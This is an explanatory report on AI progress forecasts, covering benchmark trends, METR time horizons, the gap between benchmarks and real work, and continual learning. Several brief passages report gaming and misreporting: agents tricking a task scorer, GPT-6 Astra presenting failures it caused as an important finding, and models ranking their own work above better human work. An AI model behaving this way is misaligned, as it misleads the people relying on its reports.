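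In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best models' scores had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Scores for non-reasoning models had risen by 6 points a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, with data back to 2021, found that the pace increased from about 8 points a year to about 15 in April 2024.

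Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on its release on 9 November 2026, five points above the previous high, GPT-6 Astra's 169. Epoch AI's trend line had projected about 168 for that date, with a 90% interval reaching almost exactly 174, so the record came about five months earlier than the trend projected. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, call the jump notable but "just one data point". OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record about a week later.

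How fast that makes recent progress depends on where the measurement starts. From the first reasoning models to Fable 5.2, the frontier rose by about 17 points a year. Starting from the record of April 2026 gives 22, and starting from June's gives 28. (Epoch AI also changed its scoring method in the autumn, but this moved scores by only about a point on average.)

If AGI corresponded to a score of 200, a number chosen only for illustration, progress from 174 would reach it in early 2031 at 6 points a year, in autumn 2028 at 14, and in autumn 2027 at 28. Nobody knows the right threshold, or whether one exists. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that neither of the index's top two models met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

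### Faster progress or larger models?

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested for acceleration by fitting eight curves to each of four measures, from a straight line to one that goes to infinity at a finite date, and checking how well each curve predicted later results. Three measures had sped up: the ECI, the mathematics index, and the time horizon measured by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task that AI can complete. Two separate lines fitted best, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with reasoning models starting higher and then improving two to three times as fast. But several accelerating curves did about as well, so the test couldn't establish a growth rate.

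The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent RL has not focused on. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. But the other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so the speed-up may be narrower than the ECI suggests.

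The argument about size began with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, it represented about six months of progress in two months. Todd offered four explanations: a fluke, an unusually large training run, general skills that make further progress easier, or researchers working much faster with AI's help. He thought the first two most plausible. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested a model about five times larger, and a company cannot raise its training compute by that much every few months. Such a large run brings later progress forward but does not speed up progress in the years after.

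By November a pure jump had become harder to defend. Lifland and colleagues cite METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, replots METR's data and finds that a jump at Mythos fits well if the slope afterwards is also 1.63 times steeper. Size also seems unable to explain every recent Claude model. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, at most about five times the usual outside estimate for GPT-4. The largest models, which are the ones in dispute, could be exceptions.

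In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist instead attributes the frontier's apparent renewed acceleration to a change in which company leads. OpenAI's models roughly doubled their pace of improvement in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. On this view, each company got one speed-up from large-scale RL, at different times.

OpenAI's later scores offer a rough check on this account, which gives no reason to expect a second speed-up at OpenAI. Its best models gained about 15 points a year from September 2024 to August 2025, and have gained about 19 a year since. That weakly suggests a second speed-up, but choosing different endpoints could remove most of the difference.

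### The case that returns are running out

Expanding RL took little extra compute while RL was small. When RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a developer can multiply it by ten and raise total training compute by only 9%. The next tenfold increase brings RL level with pretraining and raises the total by 82%. The one after that multiplies the total by 5.5. If the fast progress since 2024 came from the first two steps, it was a one-off gain that ends when RL uses as much compute as pretraining.

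Reasoning models also get some of their performance by writing more. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports figures from the testing company Artificial Analysis. To get the top score on its index, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task, and produced almost four times as much text as the median system. At Todd's figure of $50 an hour for American office workers, $26.54 pays for 32 minutes of work, so at that price the model is cheaper than a person only on tasks that would take the person longer than that.

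Growth in compute has slowed too. Bogaart and colleagues report that additions to the world's AI computing capacity grew about sixfold in 2023, but have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If one developer's training compute followed the same path, an exponent of 0.05 would cut reducible error by 8.6% a year at the old rate and 4.5% at the new one. Better algorithms might not make up the difference. According to *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, new algorithms save more at larger scales, so slower growth in compute would also reduce the gains from algorithms.

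Many researchers doubt that scale is enough to reach AGI. A report on the future of the field by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) included a survey of 475 people. The result that forecasters quote most, given in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, is that 76% thought scaling current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. According to The Decoder, the panel behind the report pointed to weak long-term planning, no continual learning, no human-like memory of events, and poor causal reasoning.

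This survey is weaker evidence about timelines than people often assume. The 76% figure isn't tied to a date and concerns scaling *current* approaches, so someone who expects AGI in 2029 after one more new idea could have answered "very unlikely". Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, and the survey was conducted before most of the progress in reasoning models.

The growth of new capacity slowed at about the time the ECI sped up. If progress simply followed spending growth, the ECI should have slowed too. Sceptics can answer that RL temporarily covered the shortfall, and that the total stock of chips keeps growing quickly for a while after additions slow. Both points are reasonable, but they imply a slowdown that had not appeared by November 2026.

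Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so those who said that pretraining had stalled were largely right about OpenAI in that period. But *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that since February 2026 the loss has been falling by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast as before. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes the data as confirmation that pretraining still brings gains.

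Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. With GPT-4o, OpenAI began dividing text into longer pieces, which are harder to predict, so the flat stretch may hide some progress. That change came too early to explain the fall in 2026, but the test set is small. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also leaves out RL entirely.

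### Observations that would separate the views

The next few record-setting models should help to tell a jump from an acceleration. These are rough projections for the ECI frontier, starting from November 2026:

| If November's scores were | May 2027 | November 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| A fluke, with a return to the old trend | 175 | 182 |
| A one-off jump, followed by the old pace | 181 | 188 |
| The start of progress at twice the old pace | 188 | 202 |

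Individual models scatter by several points around the trend, so one release in May would be weak evidence. By November 2027 the last two rows are 14 points apart, which is hard to explain as scatter.

Scores alone can't show whether a company's gains came from using a larger model. Developers would also have to publish how much compute they used for each model's pretraining and RL. If new models beat old ones at equal compute, the gains came from better methods. If each gain requires a compute budget several times larger once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, the sceptics are right about RL. If spending growth fell for a year or two while the ECI kept rising at the same pace, that would be strong evidence against the sceptics. Tests like WeirdML also matter, because an acceleration that appears only in areas where companies have concentrated their training gives little reason to expect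 AGI sooner.

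## Whether benchmark results carry over to real tasks

Forecasters who expect test scores to keep rising must still decide what those scores imply about ordinary work. By late 2026, the best AI systems could finish software tasks that take a professional about a week, but none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

### Why a high score can mislead

Benchmark designers need tasks that are the same for every system and easy to score, so they usually write everything the system needs into the instructions and have a program check the answer. Ordinary work is seldom like this. An employee asked for "a chart for the newsletter" has to find out which data to use, remember what the editor disliked last time, and judge when the chart is good enough.

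Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) write in *We tried to automate Epoch* that designers often set a benchmark's difficulty according to what earlier AI could do, without comparing it with human performance. Developers also sometimes train models towards a benchmark, much as schools teach to an exam.

A benchmark with realistic tasks can still score them unrealistically. In SWE-bench, models try to fix real faults in open-source software, and automatic tests check whether each change works. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), human maintainers rejected half of the changes that passed, citing code quality and broken conventions. At that rate, a model whose changes pass the tests on 80% of tasks would produce acceptable work on only 40%.

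Much of the dispute is about the difference between verifiable tasks and judgement tasks. The result of a verifiable task can be checked quickly and reliably, as with a proof or a program with tests. In a judgement task, such as choosing a research direction, success is hard to define or takes a long time to become clear. Reinforcement learning works best on verifiable tasks because it needs a reliable signal of success, and benchmarks tend to use them for the same reason. So scores are highest on the work that companies find easiest to train models for.

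### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) to express AI ability in units that people understand. It soon became central to arguments about timelines. Transformer's essay *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs."

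METR starts by measuring how long tasks take people. It paid professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the 228 tasks in the suite it used through most of 2026, usually with about four attempts at each. A task's "human time" is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so successes of one hour and four hours give a human time of two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings and used an expert's estimate.

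Next, an AI agent attempts each task, normally six times. A program scores each run, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent tricked the scorer. METR then fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

A higher α means a more capable agent, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is 0.5, which equals 2^(α/β). The 80% horizon is the value of t at which p is 0.8.

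In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) gives the horizons of OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points determine β, which is about 0.56, and so the rest of the curve. The horizon would be about 4 minutes at 95% and about 30 seconds at 99%. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate. But the calculation shows that a model with a two-hour horizon at 50% can still be far too unreliable to be trusted with two-hour tasks.

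METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* addresses several misreadings of the measure. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are for people, not how long the AI works. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people. Success rates also vary between tasks, so a model doesn't have a 50% chance on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

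The people METR timed also had no prior context for the tasks, like new hires or freelancers. Someone who already knew the project would often have been faster. Partly for this reason, METR says that even an eight-hour time horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs.

The horizons are imprecise. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that affects all tasks equally shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope.

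ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's stronger professionals tended to get the harder tasks. If they did, the measured times would be too short for long tasks in particular, and the slope would be wrong too.

### What a tenfold increase means

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that assumption on METR's public data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. In the simpler of their two models, they replaced log₂(t) with a flexible curve f:

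ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

The curve is the same for every AI system. It never falls, but it can rise steeply in one place and hardly at all in another. Both models predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's approach did, on all 12 scores.

The curve is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. In this suite, a task that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes 3. A system therefore needs only a small gain in ability to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one, but a much larger gain to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though the two jumps look identical on METR's chart.

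The flat stretch has a limited effect on the recent trend, because it mostly involves systems from the GPT-4 era, and the old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, and their estimates of each system's underlying ability, once rescaled, match METR's published horizons almost exactly. METR's chart may measure ability on these tasks well but label it in slightly the wrong units.

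The tasks behind the time-horizon chart reach only about 30 hours, and nobody knows how difficulty rises with task length beyond that. If month-long tasks are barely harder than week-long ones, horizons will shoot up with little change in ability, but if they are much harder, horizons will stall even though AI is improving as fast as before. A forecaster who extends the trend to year-long tasks is assuming that the relationship between length and difficulty stays the same.

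How the horizon grows over time is also uncertain. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026), the horizon reaches 125 years of human work in mid-2032 if it doubles steadily, but in late 2029 if the curve bends upwards. The data were not enough to determine which trajectory is correct.

### METR's update of November 2026

By spring 2026, the task suite was almost too easy to measure the best systems. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had few very long tasks, and human completion times were more often guesses for those than for shorter tasks. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

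On 20 November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR added one set of tasks that would take experts far longer than anything in the old suite. It also added a set of open-ended tasks, including some that depend on judgement and are relevant to automating AI research.

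The exponential trend continued on longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information's report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, with the length doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR's original data had shown a doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or more exactly every 196 days (METR, 2026). But METR's (2026) note on the limits of the measure estimates that task length had already grown about sixfold in the nine months after the original paper, or one doubling every three and a half months.

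The two rates give timelines that differ by more than a year. Going from a work week to a work year takes between five and six doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes about 20 months, until the summer of 2028. At 196 days per doubling, it takes three years.

The new figure also depends on estimated human times for the longest tasks. If the estimates for week-long tasks are double the true times and those for short tasks are right, the chart shows one doubling too many. That would noticeably change a rate measured over a year, though it couldn't erase the trend.

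Results on the judgement tasks were weaker. In one, AI models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Sources disagree about how well AI models did at designing evaluations. Newsroom America reports that METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The same article quotes METR as grading newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work, which seems to contradict that grade.

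METR's wording supports the more limited conclusion that the best designs have gone from plainly inadequate to roughly acceptable in a year. A research group might not bother to run a roughly acceptable design, so the grade and the verdict on usefulness may both be right. The grade shows the direction of change, while the verdict shows how much of the researchers' work AI could have taken over in November.

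OpenAI reported a similar gap that week. Its models did worse on real tasks assigned by employees than on the tasks in METR's original suite, which were easier and more verifiable. The two sets differ in both difficulty and how easily a computer can check the work, so this comparison can't show which difference causes the gap.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. People graded the results against a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. Only a score of 100% meant that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to a model.

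The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues stress that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, since the models may have met mainly the easier requirements. On every task, the models' work would have been sent back for revision if a person had submitted it.

Some of the failures would be hard for an automatic scorer to catch. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but gave them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models' abilities. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but made a chart too crowded to understand. The models did better at coding and data analysis, where the tasks were clearly defined.

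In results from November 2026, Hong again found that none of six recent models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

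Similar gains on a general benchmark index seem to have come with quite different gains on real work, which is evidence against treating such an index as a measure of usefulness. Between the October and November models, Anthropic's index score rose by about 8 points, from 166 to 174, and its score on tasks from Epoch AI's work rose from 65% to 82%. OpenAI's index score rose by about 5 points, but its work score stayed at 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's. With so few tasks, some of this difference could be luck, and the comparison assumes that both rounds were equally demanding.

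Tasks can also become automatable more suddenly than average scores suggest. Suppose a task has ten independent requirements and the work is usable only if it meets all of them. A model that meets each one 65% of the time produces usable work about 1% of the time. At 82% the figure is 14%, and at 95% it is 60%. Real requirements aren't independent, but the pattern suggests why scores can rise for years with little economic effect before further gains have a large one.

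Epoch AI dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The finding that no model met the standard therefore applies only to the tasks that remained.

### Measuring developers directly

Another approach is to measure directly whether AI helps people get more done. In 2025 METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects, with AI allowed on a randomly chosen subset of tasks. They took 19% longer with AI, though they believed it had made them faster. People with long timelines often cite the trial, but it used models from early 2025 and the result is now out of date.

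METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a follow-up published in February 2026. The newer models seemed to speed developers up substantially, but METR no longer trusted the study's design to measure the size of the speedup. Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work and didn't want to risk having to do it without AI.

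Withholding tasks from the trial can hide a real speed-up. For example, a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour without AI. AI cuts five of them to 20 minutes and makes no difference to the others, so the ten hours become 6 hours 40 minutes, a speed-up of 1.5 times. If the developer withholds the five tasks on which AI helps, the trial shows no speed-up. METR therefore thinks the true effect was probably larger than its raw data suggested. Developers had also begun to run several agents at once, so the time spent on each task no longer showed how much they produced.

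METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tests a design that avoids both problems. All participants do the same task with AI help, but the model they use is assigned at random. In the pilot, participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a script for fine-tuning AI models. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

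That is a large improvement from one model to a later one, though the pilot can't show how either compares with working unaided. The task is also easy to check, because anyone can time a script. So the developer studies show that AI's help with programming has grown since early 2025, but not whether its help with work that is harder to check has grown as fast.

### A lag, or a different kind of work?

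People with short timelines tend to think that AI's performance on real jobs lags behind its benchmark scores but will catch up. METR compared AI time horizons, the length of tasks AI can complete measured by how long they take humans, across several fields. The horizons differed in length but grew along similar exponential trends. If that holds generally, a field where AI is far behind will reach today's programming level after a fixed number of doublings. Requiring greater reliability would also only add a delay, since the horizons for 50% and 80% success have followed very similar trends.

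This allows a rough estimate of the delay. The reliability rows in the table come from GPT-5's fitted curve, on the assumption that the curve's shape stays the same.

| What the work demands beyond a 50% success rate on METR's tasks | Doublings needed | Delay at 3.6 months each | Delay at 196 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% success | 2.5 | 9 months | 16 months |
| 95% success | 5.2 | 19 months | 34 months |
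| 99% success | 8.1 | 29 months | 52 months |
| A field with horizons 10 times shorter | 3.3 | 12 months | 21 months |
| A field with horizons 1,000 times shorter | 10 | 36 months | 64 months |

These delays add up, so AI would be able to do a job that needs 95% reliability in a field with horizons ten times shorter about two and a half years later than the headline number suggests, even at the fast rate. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. "A lag of months" is therefore right for work that resembles programming but too optimistic for much other work. Even the long delays in the table are far shorter than the decades some forecasters expect.

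Sceptics doubt that the trends are parallel. They think tasks that a computer can check are the easier part of work, and that progress there is fast because training there is easy. If horizons on judgement tasks double once a year while those on verifiable tasks double every 3.6 months, a tenfold gap grows to about fiftyfold after one year, and judgement tasks do not lag by a fixed amount of time.

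Outside software, the time a task takes a human may not be a good measure of how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite work by Mertens and colleagues, who found that this time predicted AI success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. If longer tasks aren't reliably harder for AI, forecasters can't use growth in time horizons to predict when AI will be able to do them.

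Sceptics also have a plausible explanation for why benchmark gains might not carry over to real tasks. To train a model on judgement tasks, a developer needs a way to tell good work from bad. Experts can do this, but they are slow and expensive. An AI grader would be cheap, but METR found that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and Epoch AI found that models ranked their own work above better human work. Training on such a grader's scores might produce models that score higher with the grader but are no better at the job.

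The evidence so far fits a middle position better than either extreme. AI's grades for designing evaluations improved within a year, as did its ability to make an acceptable chart, which counts against the idea that judgement is out of reach for current methods. But a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" gives only two points on a coarse scale, which isn't enough to calculate a doubling time. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

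### Evidence that would separate the two readings

The most useful data would come from giving the same judgement tasks to several generations of models, with graders who don't know whether a person or an AI produced the work. For each generation, researchers could then measure how much earlier models had reached the same score on verifiable tasks. If that interval stays constant, at a year for example, the people who predict a lag are right, but if it grows with each generation, the sceptics are right. The tasks would also have to stay private, since a developer that trained on them could raise its models' test scores without improving their judgement in real work.

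Sample size is a serious obstacle. With 11 tasks marked pass or fail, a model that truly succeeds half the time could easily score anywhere between about 20% and 80%. Narrowing that range to five points either side of 50% would take almost 400 tasks, and experts would have to grade every model on each one. Grading against detailed lists of requirements, like Epoch AI's, gives more information per task but doesn't make the tasks more varied.

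Researchers could run a cheaper test of AI models as graders by showing them and human experts pairs of reports, designs or research plans and asking which is better. If the models came to agree with experts as often as experts agree with one another, even when one of the pair was the model's own work, developers would have an inexpensive training signal for judgement tasks, and sceptics would lose much of their reason to expect slower progress on those tasks. If models kept failing this test while their programming horizons grew from weeks to months, people with short timelines would have to explain how training could produce judgement that the models can't recognise.

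## Tacit knowledge, memory and learning on the job

The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in the 1960s that people know more than they can tell. Someone can pick out a friend's face in a crowd without being able to explain how. Much of an employee's value comes from this tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing a job and cannot fully write down. An accountant, for example, learns over the years which client sends receipts late and which emails marked urgent can wait.

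An AI model normally starts each task without any of this. Its weights, the numbers that hold what it learned in training, stay fixed after release. If half of a worker's value comes from context built up over months, a model could beat every human on self-contained tests and still be unable to replace the worker. METR's time horizons provide little evidence of how much such context matters, because the people METR timed had no prior context either.

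Neural networks can learn tacit knowledge from examples, as they do when they learn to recognise faces without anyone writing down a rule. But the examples for a particular job mostly exist inside that job, so learning its tacit knowledge depends largely on whether AI can learn from them once it is there. Researchers call this continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after deployment, without the developer training a new model.

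### Patel's argument of June 2025

In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel doubted that AGI was close, mainly because language models lacked continual learning. He had spent more than a hundred hours using the models to build small tools that tidied transcripts, chose clips and helped write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these short text-in, text-out tasks.

Patel was less concerned that the mark was low than that it never rose. A human editor who picks a bad clip hears why, sees how the audience responds, and does slightly better next week. With a model, the user can only rewrite the instructions. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written notes to another beginner, who couldn't learn to play from them however good they were.

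Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped that day, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher, had said on Patel's podcast that companies could automate white-collar tasks within five years even if progress stalled. Patel's reasoning for his 2032 median was looser. He saw no obvious way to fit continual learning into existing models, but he considered seven years a long time in AI, since GPT-1 had only just come out seven years earlier.

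If models could learn on the job, copies of a model could pool what they learn, so one system might in effect learn every job at once. Patel thought such a system could become superintelligent without further advances in algorithms. On this view, the lack of this ability delays AGI, but change will be more abrupt once AGI arrives.

Kokotajlo replied under the essay that he and Patel disagreed about little else. Patel gave even odds that AI would be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and Kokotajlo expected comparable skill at about the same time. Patel's estimate for continual learning was 2032, while Kokotajlo's was the end of 2028 because he expected automated programmers, and then automated researchers, to find the missing ideas much sooner.

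### Four ways for a model to remember

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which presents a test of AI agents, describes all the candidate remedies with one equation:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the model's weights, s is what the system stores outside the weights, e is the latest experience, and U is the update rule. Long context and written notes change only s, while fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change θ.

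| Method | What it stores | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long context | The full record, word for word | The model processes the record again at each step | The record outgrows the space |
| Notes and retrieval | Summaries, with a search to find them | Extra work to write and search them | Notes omit reasons or go out of date |
| Fine-tuning on experience | Changes to the weights | Repeated training, and separate weights for each customer | New learning overwrites old skills |
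| Reinforcement learning at work | Changes to the weights that favour what succeeded | Many attempts, with a reliable verdict on each | Verdicts are too few or too noisy |

Long context works well within a session. Patel found that a model co-writing an essay with him gave poor suggestions for four paragraphs, then good ones once it had seen his rewrites. The difficulty is the length of context that months of work would require. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026), he estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 2 million over six months of eight-hour working days, not counting anything the person sees or does.

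Rereading also takes a lot of computation. Suppose an agent does 100 tasks, each adding 10,000 words to its record. It processes 1 million words in total if it starts afresh each time, but 50.5 million if it rereads the whole record once per task. Developers can reduce the computation by saving intermediate calculations, but it still grows faster than the number of tasks.

So agents compress their records of past work. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, summarises its session when the record gets long. Patel complained that it would then undo an improvement he and the agent had worked hard to find, because the summary left out the reason for it. Other systems save many short notes and retrieve the few that seem most relevant. These notes can also go wrong over time. *Holding a Steady Course* (2026), a paper on learning agents, cites a study called *Useful memories become faulty when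 continuously updated by LLMs*.

Fine-tuning puts experience into the weights, where it takes up no space in the context. Its characteristic problem is catastrophic forgetting, which researchers first demonstrated in 1989. A toy model with two weights, w₁ and w₂, shows how this happens. Both weights start at 1. An old task requires them to sum to 2, which they do. A new task requires w₁ = 3. Training on the new task alone raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ at 1, so the sum becomes 4 and the model fails the old task. Weights of 3 and −1 would satisfy both tasks, but nothing in the new data pushes w₂ towards −1.

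The most direct way to reduce forgetting is replay, which mixes old examples in with the new ones. Developers can also penalise changes to weights that old tasks depend on, or freeze the original weights and train a small add-on for each new task. These methods help, but someone still has to choose what to train on and check that nothing else broke. In Kokotajlo's *AI 2027* scenario, developers get round this by repeating the fine-tuning every week, and eventually every day, with more and more data from real work.

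A model trained by reinforcement learning at work would have too few attempts to learn from. Patel says that in a common training method, the model makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each practice problem. A video editor who delivers two videos a week gets 52 results in six months, each for a different video, and a video may draw a small audience for reasons unrelated to the editing.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, answered in the comments on the 2025 essay that people probably learn at work in much this way, by noticing that something went well or badly and changing a lot after a single case. He thought models were worse at judging their own results, a weakness that also shows up on judgement tasks, and worse at learning from each one, but that both were differences of degree and already shrinking. He suspected that ordinary fine-tuning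 with a little reinforcement learning would be enough for the podcast chores, and that no company had yet packaged it as an easy feature.

### How much data a person needs

Sample efficiency is how much a system learns from a given amount of data or experience. A system that learns continually could still be useless in an office if it needed ten thousand examples to learn each lesson.

Patel estimates that a person takes in about 210 million words by adulthood, assuming 2,000 words an hour, 16 waking hours a day, for 18 years. He puts the training data of frontier models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and says this is close to a million times what a person takes in. That is right for the upper end of his range, but for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens the ratio is about 50,000.

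A LessWrong post, *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, argues that most of the gap in sample efficiency between children and language models comes from an unfair comparison that leaves out what children see. The optic nerves carry perhaps 12 million bits of distinct information a second, which adds up to 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits over the 200 million seconds a child has been awake by age 12. A text collection of 40 trillion tokens, at about 4 bits of information each, holds 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. By that count, the child has received about 15 times as much data as a model trained on that text.

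A serious weakness of this reply is that people born blind miss nearly all of that data and are about as capable as anyone else. Patel, Gwern (in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*) and the neuroscience-minded AI researcher Steven Byrnes all make this objection. Vision may provide a lot of bits but little of what makes people intelligent.

Prior knowledge is a better explanation. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* cites an experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018), who disguised a simple video game so that ladders, keys and monsters no longer looked like what they were. People took more than 20 minutes to finish the disguised game but under two to finish the original, because they already knew what things like ladders were for. A teenager who learns to drive in 20 or 30 hours likewise starts with about 16 years of experience with moving objects.

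Evolution could also have supplied some of the knowledge, but the human genome has little room for it. Its about 3 billion letters fit in less than a gigabyte, while Patel puts the size of a frontier model in terabytes. The genome may encode a good learning procedure and good innate drives, but it cannot hold anything like a full set of trained connections.

Another candidate is size. The brain has perhaps 150 trillion synapses, and larger models need less data. Patel answers with the scaling law from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper, which separates the effects of model size N and training data D:

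L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

If a developer divides a fixed compute budget between size and data in the best way, the two removable terms stand in the ratio β to α. An infinitely large model would have no size term at all. The data term could then grow by a factor of 1 + β/α before the loss returned to its old level, so the model would need less data by a factor of

(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the paper's estimates of α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the saving is about 8.5-fold. Companies often train models smaller than the formula recommends, to make them cheaper to run, and those models would gain more from being larger. If the size term were three times the data term, the saving would be about 140-fold. That is still far less than 50,000-fold, although nobody knows whether the formula holds for models anywhere near the size of a brain.

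Some of the remaining gap probably exists because companies have had plenty of text, and so little reason to make models learn more from each page. Where data is scarce, researchers have done much better. EfficientZero V2, a game-playing system that learns a model of its environment and plans inside it, beat the average human score across a set of 26 Atari games after the equivalent of two hours of play. But it beat people on only 15 of the games, and it did badly where success required long exploration. It also uses far more computation on each moment of experience, as the LessWrong post expects most such gains to require.

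In reply to the post, Byrnes argued that a fair comparison still favours the brain, because nobody has an algorithm that can spend 18 simulated years watching videos, reading and exploring virtual worlds, and then learn to drive a real car in 30 hours. Such an algorithm would have been a much easier route to self-driving cars than the one Waymo and Tesla took.

Current models can learn quickly within a context, but they have trouble making that learning permanent. A good model can read the documentation for unfamiliar software once and use it correctly, which looks a lot like human efficiency. Learning by changing its weights takes far more data. Patel points out that an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, whereas AI companies hire hundreds of experts to produce examples for each skill. What people gain from evolution and childhood can't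 explain this difference, because the model has already had its general education.

### What the memory tests found

Testing whether a system learns is harder than testing whether it is good. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, ran every system in two ways, once with its experience of earlier problems and once starting afresh on each. They then measured how much of the available room for improvement the experience had filled:

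gain = (reward with experience − reward without) / (maximum reward − reward without)

A system that scores 0.40 afresh and 0.55 with experience, out of a possible 1, has a gain of 0.15/0.60, or 25%.

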